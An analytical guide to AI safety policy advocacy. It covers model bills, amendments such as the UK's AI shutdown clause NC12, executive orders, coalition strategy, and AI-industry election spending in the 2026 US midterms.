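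A package like this gives more people a reason to support it. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected to the audits because they might expose trade secrets, but it supported the effort in general and liked the education and workforce provisions.

A bill this broad may have to get through several committees, and negotiators can drop the audits while keeping the popular parts. A small advocacy group would struggle to write the whole package, but it can write one good section and look for an office that is assembling a larger bill.

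### Which legislators copy bills

Most research on model bills concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with businesses to write bills for use in many states. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared the wording of ALEC's models with state legislation and looked at who had sponsored the matching bills. He found that legislators relied on ALEC more when they lacked the time, staff or experience to develop bills themselves, and that conservative legislators used its models more than others did.

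These findings fit Hall and Deardorff's view of lobbying as free help for legislators who already agree. They also suggest that an AI safety group is more likely to find legislators willing to use a complete bill in a state legislature with few staff than in Congress. Legislators with few staff are also the least able to notice a coverage clause that leaves out the largest developer.

*Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, used a computer program to compare nearly a million bills with known model legislation. It found that over eight years legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from model legislation, and that more than 2,100 of those bills became law.

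So about one copied bill in five passed. This rate doesn't measure the effect of a model bill, because some sponsors would have written a similar bill without one. The total number of copied bills is also probably too low, since the program could only find copies of models that the reporters had collected, and it would have missed bills whose sponsors had thoroughly rewritten a model.

Outside groups are already writing model bills on AI. The *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025), from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, lists examples from a civil rights group, ALEC, and Workday, which sells software for managing employees. ALEC's *Model State Artificial Intelligence Act* would set up a state office to look for regulations that hold back AI development. Legislators can therefore get a free draft as easily from groups that want less regulation as from groups that want more.

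### Who wrote the law?

Critics of model bills object that voters can't tell whose interests a law serves if an outside group wrote it but it carries a legislator's name. The 2019 investigation cited bills with "asbestos transparency" in their titles. They sounded like help for people with asbestos diseases, but businesses had promoted them to make it harder for victims to win compensation.

An advocate can answer much of this objection by publishing the draft under the group's own name. CAIP did so with both editions. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says that the group wrote the text and names Daniel Greenberg, the parliamentary lawyer who helped, so an MP who distrusts ControlAI knew from the start to read it carefully. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) identified ControlAI as the drafter the day before Sobel introduced the bill.

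Publishing a model bill reveals less about outside drafting when an office borrows only a few clauses. Green-Lowe wouldn't name the three offices that accepted CAIP's edits, because naming them would have seriously breached Washington's norms. A voter reading one of those bills couldn't tell which sentences came from CAIP. Advocates who defend outside drafting by saying they publish everything should admit that this part of their work is private.

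A bill can be credited to the wrong people even when its drafter has been publicly named. *The Dawn of Regulation*, an online article about CAIP's 2024 bill, attributes the bill to the US Senate and three senators, none of whom had sponsored it. A legislator who introduces an outsider's bill can reduce this confusion by naming the drafter in the first press release. Readers would then know whom to ask about details such as the hospitals that fall just short of $1 billion.

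## Drafting amendments and executive orders

A complete bill needs a sponsor, a willing committee and floor time. Advocates who can't get all three can try something smaller, such as an amendment to a bill already moving through the legislature or an executive order, which doesn't require a vote.

### Suggesting edits to a bill

The edits that three congressional offices accepted from CAIP would, by Green-Lowe's account, have done things like give a safety office more power, keep safety officials financially independent, or make sure that a new power went to an agency able to use it. Changes like these can take very few words. Suppose a bill sets up an office to inspect AI developers and lets it accept their donations. An advocate could send the sponsor's staff this edit:

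> On page 12, line 8, strike "may accept funds from any developer" and insert "may not accept funds from any developer that it inspects".

Staff can immediately use an edit that gives the page, line and new wording, whereas a memo about conflicts of interest leaves them to find the line and fix it themselves. The advocate should add a sentence giving the reason for the edit and check what else it changes. For example, if the edit stops an office from accepting donations and those were its main income, the bill needs another source of money. Page and line numbers shift between versions, so the edit has to match the latest one.

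The best time to send an edit is before the office introduces the bill, when the sponsor can accept the change without asking anyone. After that, a member usually has to offer it as an amendment in committee or on the floor and win a vote.

None of the three bills became law. Green-Lowe blames the 118th Congress (2023–2024), which he calls historically unproductive. He may be right, but even in a better session Congress passes only a few percent of bills, so three failures were to be expected however good the edits were. They do show the main weakness of this tactic, which is that an edit can become law only if the bill containing it does.

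### Must-pass bills

An advocate can reduce that risk by choosing a bill that Congress can't easily abandon. Green-Lowe names the annual defence authorisation and the government funding bill, which in practice is a dozen spending bills that Congress often combines. He wrote in 2025 that several offices had invited CAIP to suggest AI safety measures for the 2026 versions and it had submitted fifteen proposals.

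Lawmakers can block a proposal for the defence bill at several stages. The House and Senate armed services committees collect members' requests early in the year, so an advocate needs an office to submit the idea by then. Members can offer amendments when each committee votes on its text, and again on the floor. In the House, members often submit more than a thousand floor amendments, and the Rules Committee decides which ones get a debate. Senior members of the two committees then negotiate a single text and can drop a measure that one chamber has already passed, so an ally on either committee is more useful than several elsewhere.

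It is unclear whether any of CAIP's fifteen proposals reached the final text of the defence act, which Trump signed in December 2025, after CAIP had closed. The act's AI measures include a Pentagon committee to consider the risks of much more capable systems, and security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys. But other groups and the Pentagon itself also wanted AI measures, so a resemblance to one of CAIP's proposals would be weak evidence of its influence. CAIP's closure probably hurt its proposals' chances, since nobody was left to follow up during the final negotiations.

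Those measures also show that a defence bill can most easily govern the Pentagon and its suppliers. Members can add broader rules, but these attract more opposition. A spending bill is narrower still. It can fund an agency or forbid it to spend money on something, usually for one year.

Amending a must-pass bill is a better choice than introducing a new one when the proposal is short, fits the bill's subject and has no organised opposition. A licensing system for frontier AI meets none of those conditions. Opponents can also use must-pass bills, and supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried this in 2025 but failed.

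### Amendments in the UK Parliament

British amendments can be very short. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates security rules for essential services. According to UK Parliament's published list, their amendment would insert ", an AI product or service" after "engine" in clause 7.

According to a note under the amendment, it "probes" whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers generative AI. Members use a probing amendment to make a minister explain what the government thinks a clause means, and then usually withdraw it. The minister's answer goes on the record, and courts can sometimes consult it if the law's wording is ambiguous. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) contains another example, in which Clement-Jones proposed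 deleting a power for ministers to change the scrutiny rules for a code of practice. Probing amendments let advocates find out with little effort whether a bill already does what they want.

Only a member can table an amendment, and the amendment has to fall within the scope of the bill. The cybersecurity bill was a good place to add rules on AI emergencies because it already covered data centres and gave ministers a general power to make regulations.

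### New clause 12

Alex Sobel used that opening on 18 March 2026 for new clause 12 (NC12), a shutdown amendment that ControlAI helped him draft. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors, of whom seven were Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. They ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Sir Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right, so the clause was hard to dismiss as one party's project.

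NC12 would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down data centres or AI systems. Computer Weekly called the proposal a "kill switch", but NC12 would not have created that power directly, and a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make the regulations.

The power would have applied only in an emergency, for which NC12 set three conditions. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

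- there was a security or operational failure in a computer network that the bill covers;
- an AI system running in a data centre had caused it or contributed to it; and
- the failure carried a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. If officials switched systems off themselves, the operator could have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled the requirements or ordered compensation. Data centres would also have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and practise for one.

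The full text of NC12, in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), has two weaknesses. First, it covers an emergency only if the AI system causing it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model, such as the one in the Hugging Face breach, would probably not count. Second, it makes it an offence for a data centre to neglect its preparations, but does not expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order. Ministers could perhaps have closed both gaps in the regulations, but closing them in the clause is safer.

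NC12 mentions superintelligence but does not define it, although ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that it does and that it could have been the first law to do so. The clause would have required ministers to report every six months on possible causes of an emergency, including AI systems that could escape human oversight. It gives "systems described as 'superintelligent AI'" as one example of such systems, but a court could not use that phrase to decide whether a particular system was superintelligent.

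MPs debated NC12 on 16 June in a single group with dozens of other proposals. Most amendments in such a group never get their own vote, and the government usually wins the votes that are held. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted on three amendments that day. They rejected one, for a strategy on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, though its Liberal Democrat sponsor said it had support across the House. According to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026), the bill went to the Lords the next day. It did not include NC12.

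### The government's own clause

The idea of an AI kill switch came back after the Hugging Face breach, when Clement-Jones proposed one in the Lords. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in early September that peers were calling for such powers. The government resisted, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

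The government then partly shifted its position, saying on 12 October that it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks (HSF Kramer, *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)*, 2026). On 19 October (the date given in Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*), it tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, leaving the detail to regulations.

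Critics objected to the new clause for opposite reasons. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, complained in an opinion article, *Cyber security*, that it does too little. The clause applies once a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent has caused an incident, and it leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. Both objections can be right, because a power can be broad and still apply only after an incident. When MPs debated the bill again in late November, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

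NC12 probably deserves little of the credit. Miller says the Hugging Face breach is widely seen as the reason for the new clause, and the dates fit. But the cybersecurity bill was already in progress when the breach happened, so ministers could add a response to it within months. They did not want to pass anything in Sobel's separate bill on superintelligence.

In March, the Lords had similarly voted by 203 to 148 for Kidron's amendment to another government bill. The amendment would make it an offence to supply an AI chatbot without assessing whether it might help terrorists. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* reports that the minister objected to criminalising people who had no intent or knowledge. Peers also backed a government amendment that let a minister change online safety law later by regulation. Kidron said it "creates powers, but offers no promise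 of protection".

MPs can reverse an amendment that wins a vote in the Lords. Advocates who propose a specific duty should also expect ministers to offer a flexible power to make regulations instead, and decide beforehand whether they would accept it. A power is worth having if ministers are likely to use it. If they aren't, advocates could ask for a deadline by which ministers must make the regulations.

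### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction to the people who work for the president. It can direct agencies to test AI systems, change what they buy or start writing a regulation. It can also affect companies indirectly, because a developer that wants government contracts has to meet the government's terms.

An executive order can't create a new duty for private companies unless the Constitution or a statute already gives the president that power. The leading case dates from 1952, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised the seizure.

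An advocate in a hurry might ignore this and propose:

> Developers of frontier AI models shall report serious safety incidents to the government.

No agency is responsible, there is no deadline, and nothing explains why a company would have to obey. A better version is:

> Within 90 days of the date of this order, the Secretary of Commerce shall use the Defense Production Act to require developers of frontier AI models to report serious safety incidents to the Department of Commerce.

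The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the government direct and study industries that matter to national defence, and collect information from companies. A developer could argue in court that Congress never meant this information-gathering power to cover AI incidents, so the advocate should attach a page arguing that the law covers them.

Under an order that President Kennedy signed in 1962, a draft executive order must cite its legal authority and go first to the president's budget office, which consults the affected agencies. The Justice Department then checks whether the draft is lawful, and the Office of the Federal Register looks for clerical errors. White House lawyers and policy staff also work on the text, and can speed up or rearrange these steps. Outsiders have no formal way to submit a draft, so they normally send it to a White House adviser or to the agency that would carry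 out the order.

### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 gave federal agencies well over a hundred tasks. Its strongest provision used the Defense Production Act much as the second draft above does. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the limit in Sanders and Casar's later bill, had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. They did not have to pass those tests, so a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release it.

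In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make this reporting routine, but had not finished it when Biden left office. On his first day, Trump revoked 78 presidential orders and memoranda, including this one. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the order and undo anything that conflicted with his policy.

The unfinished regulation was easy to abandon. If the department had completed it, the new administration would normally have had to propose a replacement, take public comments and defend the change in court. The Trump administration did keep the AI Safety Institute, which the department had set up just after Biden signed the order, though it changed the institute's name and emphasis. An advocate who works on an order should therefore press agencies to finish regulations early and to build things that a later administration may find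 useful.

### Should advocates have backed it?

Some people in the AI safety movement now think that backing Biden's executive order on AI was a mistake, because an order is tied to one president and his party. They argue that advocates turned a fairly neutral subject into a Democratic one by working with the White House instead of winning Republican co-sponsors in Congress. The order itself did little to reduce catastrophic risk, and the further laws it needed became harder to pass.

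Supporters of the executive order reply that Congress was unlikely to do anything significant soon. If dangerous systems might arrive within a few years, a weak measure now could be better than a strong one that never passes. The order also made safety tests more prominent, and having to report bad results gives a company some reason to avoid getting them. It also got policymakers to discuss regulating the training of models as well as their release.

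Later events support the reply more than the criticism. Congress had passed no AI safety law by late November 2026, so there is little sign that the order displaced one. Most of the 77 other items on Trump's list had nothing to do with AI, which suggests that he would have revoked almost anything prominent that Biden had signed. If the order made AI a partisan subject, the effect did not last in Congress, where Republicans have since sponsored serious proposals such as the Kill Switch Act, which Moran worked on with Lieu.

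The critics are right about durability, though, and advocates can follow their advice by asking for an order while also seeking Republican and Democratic sponsors for a bill that does the same thing. The case for an order is strongest when agencies already have the legal power they need and can finish the job within one presidency.

### Trump's order on state laws

Trump's order of 11 December 2025 targeted state AI laws, which Congress had declined to suspend. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed independent agencies, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, to look for ways federal rules might override state ones.

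The order did not repeal any state law. The president can direct government lawyers to sue, but a court has to agree with them, and he can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress allows. In the order, he asked his advisers to prepare a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws, which comes close to admitting that an order could not. Newsom signed two more AI safety bills the following year. Other states may have been more cautious, since a threat to funding can discourage legislators even if it would fail in court.

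The executive can act much more forcefully when a statute gives it power over companies, as it did in June 2026 with the export-control directive that took Anthropic's models offline. Onwurah cited the directive in the debate on the cybersecurity bill to warn MPs about relying on American technology. According to Hansard, she described it as a decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. People drafting an order can also learn from the directive to search existing law for a usable power before asking the president to claim a new one.

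The speeds in this table are rough, and assume that the proposal succeeds.

| Vehicle | Speed | Durability | Legal reach | Work for the advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bill in Congress | Often several years | Until Congress repeals it | New duties for companies, new agencies, preemption of state law | A full draft, a sponsor, co-sponsors and support on the committee |
| Edit to a US bill in progress | Days to win acceptance, then as slow as the bill | Same as the bill | Whatever the bill can do | A few exact words and a contact in the sponsor's office |
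| Defence authorisation | Up to a year | Until repeal, or an expiry date in the text | Easiest for the Pentagon and its suppliers | A short draft early in the year, and allies on the armed services committees |
| Spending bill | Up to a year, often late | Usually one year | What agencies may spend money on | A short draft, and allies on the appropriations committees |
| Executive order | Weeks to months | Until a president revokes it | Federal agencies, and companies only under existing law or contracts | Access to the White House or an agency, and a legal argument |
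| Amendment to a UK government bill | Months | Until Parliament repeals it | Anything within the bill's scope | A clause, a member to table it, and usually the government's agreement |
| UK private member's bill | A year or more | Until Parliament repeals it | New duties and offences, with ministers' consent for new spending | A full draft, a sponsor with a good place in the queue, and usually the government's help |

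## Building a coalition

Many staffers asked CAIP what "group X" thought of a policy. Staffers who ask this usually want to know whether the bill can pass and who will complain if the member supports it. If the district's hospitals and largest employer dislike a proposal, for example, they will tell the member.

Green-Lowe describes CAIP's "grasstops" work, which meant getting to know groups that legislators already listen to, including AI companies, open-source developers, academics, AI ethics groups and copyright owners such as the record industry. Some signed CAIP's open letters, and CAIP signed theirs. Others disagreed but suggested changes that would meet their objections without weakening the policy. CAIP could then tell a legislator's office accurately who objected and why.

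It is better still if group X will tell the office itself that it supports the bill.

### What allies add

Allies can show that a proposal has support and supply expertise that the advocate lacks. A hospital association, for example, knows how long a ward can run without its computers. Allies may also have members in districts where the advocate knows nobody, which matters because constituents' calls have changed legislators' votes in field experiments. They also give legislators political cover. If an AI company accuses a legislator of opposing innovation, the legislator can reply that firefighters asked for the bill.

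*Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging how credible a coalition looks instead of examining its claims. If so, a mediocre argument from groups that look credible could beat a good one from an unknown group.

The word "coalition" covers several arrangements. Legislators who sponsor or co-sponsor a bill make the strongest commitment. Endorsers are organisations that publicly back a bill, often with a quotation for the sponsor's press release. A sign-on letter puts many organisations' names under one text, but legislators' offices know that signing takes little work. In a loose alliance, groups share news and coordinate their meetings without using a common name.

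The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) built coalitions mostly by endorsing bills. Its list names seven bills whose sponsors published its support, four of them with named sponsors from both parties. CAIP also organised students, because Green-Lowe thought that one university's AI safety group could seem naive, but that 20 together could credibly claim to speak for "America's future". Student teams from 14 universities came to CAIP's demonstration day in February 2025, and the network later grew to 25 colleges. CAIP then hoped to recruit through the national associations of teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters. This would probably have added more weight than another 25 colleges, because a legislator's office may think of all student AI safety groups as one interest.

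### From a list of groups to a joint request

Suppose an AI safety group wants a law that makes developers report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours.

Advocates building a coalition should begin by listing every group the law would affect, including likely opponents. For each group, they need to know what it wants, what it fears and which legislators listen to it. The best time to ask is before the draft is finished, while the group can still change it.

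The next step is to find a demand that several groups share, even if they disagree about AI. A hospital association may worry about ransomware, a consumer group about fraud, and an AI safety group about losing control of AI systems. All three want to hear quickly when a model has broken into someone's computers. The shared demand will usually be narrower than what the most ambitious member would ask for alone, and a joint letter may not mention extinction.

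The members then need to agree what they would give up. In this invented example, five groups say in advance how they would respond to three amendments that an opponent might offer:

| Member | Keep reports confidential | Exempt small developers | Override state reporting laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety group | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Hospital association | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
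| Start-up association | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Firefighters' union | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Consumer group | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

The coalition's decision rule determines what it can accept. If every member must agree, it can accept only the exemption. Under a two-thirds rule, which here means four of the five members, it could also accept confidentiality, and under a simple majority it could accept all three. A guide in the magazine Convergence lists these rules and a fourth, in which a leader makes the final decision after working with each partner. According to the guide, no single rule is right, and a clear, consistent process matters more.

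Majority rule is risky for a coalition because members can leave. If three members accept a provision that a union and a consumer group oppose, those two can walk out and denounce the bill, and a former supporter is a more damaging critic than a group that never joined. It would be safer to give each member a veto over one or two points that it names at the start, and to let the coalition's leader decide the rest.

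The coalition also has to choose which group speaks to each legislator. The firefighters should visit the legislator who used to run an emergency service, and the start-up association should visit the one who fears that rules will crush small companies. The safety group may be the wrong messenger even if it has done most of the work. Convergence recommends coalition leaders whom the other members already trust.

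Coalitions most often split when a bill is amended. A committee may circulate new wording the night before a markup, so someone needs every coalition member's phone number and the authority to reply. An opponent can also approach members separately, for example by offering the start-ups their exemption if they stop supporting the bill. Each endorsement should therefore state which version it covers. Otherwise, a legislator's office may keep citing the consumer group's support for a bill it now opposes.

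Bipartisan membership may help keep people working for the coalition. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups may contribute more to a coalition with ties to both parties if they take this as a sign that it will succeed.

### Do varied coalitions win more often?

Advocates often assume that a longer list of supporters is a better one. Research on Congress suggests that variety matters more than length.

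Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, studied 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. For each bill, he counted how many kinds of interest publicly supported it, such as different industries and social causes, and subtracted the number of kinds opposed. Fifty banks would count as one kind. He then looked at whether a committee had marked up the bill or sent it to the full chamber.

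Lorenz found that bills were more likely to get committee action when their supporters represented a wider variety of interests. Compared with a bill one standard deviation below the average for variety, a bill one standard deviation above it had support from about 18 more kinds of interest and a 9.3 per cent higher chance of committee action. His other figures suggest that he means percentage points. A similar increase in the number of supporting organisations, about 44, was associated with a 10.8 per cent lower chance if variety stayed the same.

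His estimates can be turned into a rough guide for a coalition that already outnumbers its opponents. Suppose its bill has a 25 per cent chance of committee action:

Ten more groups of kinds already on the list: 25 per cent → about 23 per cent

Ten more groups, each of a new kind: 25 per cent → about 29 per cent

The apparent harm from adding similar groups may not be real. When Lorenz later published the research in a journal, he reported little association between a coalition's size and committee action. It seems safest to assume that an eleventh student group adds nothing to a coalition that already has ten.

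Contributions from political action committees (PACs) made almost no difference. In Lorenz's model, an extra $2.7 million, enough for one PAC to give the legal maximum to every member of Congress, raised the odds of committee action on a bill by less than 1 per cent, and that effect could be due to chance. The choice of sponsor mattered far more than money or variety. A bill sponsored by a majority-party member of the committee had about 12 times the odds of committee action of one sponsored by a minority-party member who wasn't on it. Advocates with limited time should probably give priority to finding a better sponsor.

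In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz explains why it helps a bill to have varied supporters. Committee time is scarce, so chairs prefer bills that can survive the later stages. When many industries and causes support a bill, a chair can expect many members to have some local reason to vote for it. Varied support was more strongly associated with committee consideration under divided government, when a bill has to satisfy more people. Government will be divided again in January 2027, with a Democratic House and a Republican president.

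None of this evidence comes from an experiment. Lobbyists may join bills that already look likely to advance, and a popular idea will attract both varied supporters and a committee's attention. Lorenz argues that late joiners could explain his result only if they were disproportionately supporters from new kinds of interest. He knows of no evidence that they are, but he didn't test this directly.

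*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. More diverse coalitions were more likely to get what they wanted when many advocates were active on an issue, and less likely when few were. Junk argues that when many advocates are active, policymakers fear a backlash if they please only one side, and outside pressure pushes unlikely partners to cooperate. When few are active, the partners still have to spend time settling their differences but gain less from it.

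Advocates need the broadest alliance they can assemble for a fight over whether federal AI law should override state law, but for a bill edit about who pays a safety inspector, they may do better with two or three groups that already agree.

Evidence from the states is more favourable to large coalitions. In California between 1997 and 2018, each supporter above the average was associated with 1 to 3 per cent higher odds that a bill would pass the legislature. The odds were 20 to 25 per cent higher with the most varied coalition possible than with a coalition of only one type of group. For a bill with a 50 per cent chance of passing, odds that much higher correspond to a chance of about 55 per cent. The gains were smaller when a coalition was both very large and very varied.

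*Interest Groups and Climate Policymaking in California, 2001-2020*, by Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, found that letters from smaller, less politically active groups made climate bills more likely to get through committee. An AI safety group could ask for a letter from a rural clinic or a local charity that has never hired a lobbyist.

Coalitions can also help after a law passes, when agencies write the detailed rules. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined joint comments on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation, but not from coalitions that were merely bipartisan. An advocate may therefore need different partners for a regulation than for the bill behind it.

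### A bill with one endorser

Nobody built a coalition for the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, the bill on synthetic DNA, and only CAIP was listed as endorsing it. CAIP's own list of endorsements includes a Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act from Representative Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat, which is probably the same bill. Green-Lowe feared that a terrorist could use AI to design a dangerous protein and have the genetic material mailed to a throwaway address.

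He thought it was probably the second most important bill of 2024 on biological risks from AI, and was appalled that no other group had stepped forward. He argued that when advocates stay silent, Congress concludes that experts don't think the risk matters, and members save their political capital for something else.

The silence probably wasn't why the bill failed. On Lorenz's estimates, five more endorsers, each of a new kind, would have raised a 10 per cent chance of committee action to about 11 per cent. But five endorsements might have taken a day's work in total, which is little effort for even one more percentage point on a biosecurity bill. They might also have made it easier for the next office to introduce a similar bill.

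CAIP is partly to blame. DNA companies, public health associations and police groups all had possible reasons to support the bill, and CAIP, as the only endorser, could have called them. With about six full-time staff on average, it may not have had time, but larger groups could have made the same calls.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed another AI safety bill, SB 53, in 2025, so something other than the governor must have changed.

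Perhaps the second bill asked for less. CSIS found states converging on requiring companies to publish safety plans. Companies have less reason to fight that requirement than one that could stop a release, and the governor has less to defend if he signs it.

Another possible explanation is the pressure from California's members of Congress, which Green-Lowe blames for the veto. On that account, SB 1047's supporters had a coalition big enough to pass the bill in Sacramento but had neglected people in Washington whom the governor would listen to. A third possible explanation is that Newsom had another year to watch AI improve and to see that Congress wasn't going to act.

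These explanations lead to different advice. If the bill's contents mattered most, a coalition should decide early which provisions it can drop. If pressure from the state's members of Congress mattered most, it should approach them before the bill reaches the governor. If time was the main cause, it should try again the following year. Two bills are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since a milder bill also gives members of Congress less reason to object.

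Advocates can gauge which concessions worked by checking which opponents changed position from one bill to the next. Committee staff in California list the organisations for and against each bill in their published analyses. If a trade association opposed one bill but stayed neutral on the next, that would be evidence that a concession worked, especially if the association named the clause it had objected to.

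A coalition also has to decide whether the milder law is worth having. California's experience is encouraging, because accepting a modest law in 2025 did not stop the state from going further in 2026, when Newsom signed two more AI safety bills.

### The 99 to 1 vote

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium's supporters had tried to attach it to a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway.

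The 99 Senate votes against the moratorium exaggerate how much support there was for regulating AI. A senator could oppose the moratorium because they worried about superintelligence, because they thought states should govern themselves, or because their own state had just passed a law protecting children from chatbots. Senators who disagreed about strict AI laws could therefore vote the same way. Some may even have favored the moratorium but seen little reason to vote for it publicly once it was certain to lose.

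Blocking a measure takes a different coalition from passing one. The moratorium's opponents needed a shared objection and one successful vote to block it. To pass a federal safety law, they would have to get the same text through committees and both chambers, and then have a president willing to sign it. They would also have to decide what federal law should say and how much it should leave to the states, which the moratorium vote let them avoid.

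The FRONTIER Act's treatment of state laws is still unsettled. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* describes the same question as a central dispute between political committees funded by AI companies and those funded by the companies' critics. President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025.

An advocate who wants to turn the 99 into supporters of a bill could ask each office why it voted as it did. An office that cares about states' rights might back a federal minimum that states may exceed. One that objected only to the moratorium's length or wording might later vote for a revised version, so it doesn't belong in the coalition.

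### What AI money bought in the 2026 midterms

Opponents of regulation can also assemble allies, and they have more money to do it. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, enough to fund a small advocacy group for years. In the US, quarterly disclosure reports show which bills a company's lobbyists are working on. British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, so advocates can check which companies have seen the minister they hope to persuade.

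Since August 2025 the industry has also had a large election fund, Leading the Future. It is the biggest network of AI super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate their spending with the candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

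| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures suggest that the safety side spent more. Other counts are lower. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a tracker that found $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 congressional seats. The networks' totals may include spending that the tracker leaves out, such as spending on state races.

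Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent, compared with Public First's 59 per cent, is weak evidence of influence. A committee that backs 40 candidates in safe seats and loses seven of eight close races will also finish with 41 winners out of 48. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He put their spending on the primaries at $50.7 million.

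White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided. In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". It was a bad year for Republicans, so it would be wrong to attribute her loss entirely to voters' dislike of AI.

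The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI developers. When he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost.

Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated an opponent without gaining an ally. A legislator could still easily take the result as a warning that anyone who regulates AI will face an $8 million campaign. But the campaign also hurt Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilised AI safety advocates, and that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

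Two other sponsors of state laws won seats in Congress with Public First's help: Scott Wiener, who led the work on California's law, and Manny Rutinel, who did the same in Colorado. Advocates can cite these wins to an office that fears ending up like Bores, but nobody should promise Public First's protection, because it also backed a number of candidates who lost.

Neither network can count on the politicians it helps to support its position on AI regulation. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, but he then publicly supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal "guardrails".

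Election results may still understate what the spending achieves, because they don't count legislators who quietly drop a bill because they fear an attack. An industry that wants no new federal law can also succeed by stalling a bill at just one stage. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network had just over $20 million left, according to Stan, and UA.News reports that it plans to spend again in 2028.

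### The safety side's own money

The source of Public First's money creates a problem for groups that work with it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for elections, but money that covers a group's salaries and research can free other donations for campaigning.

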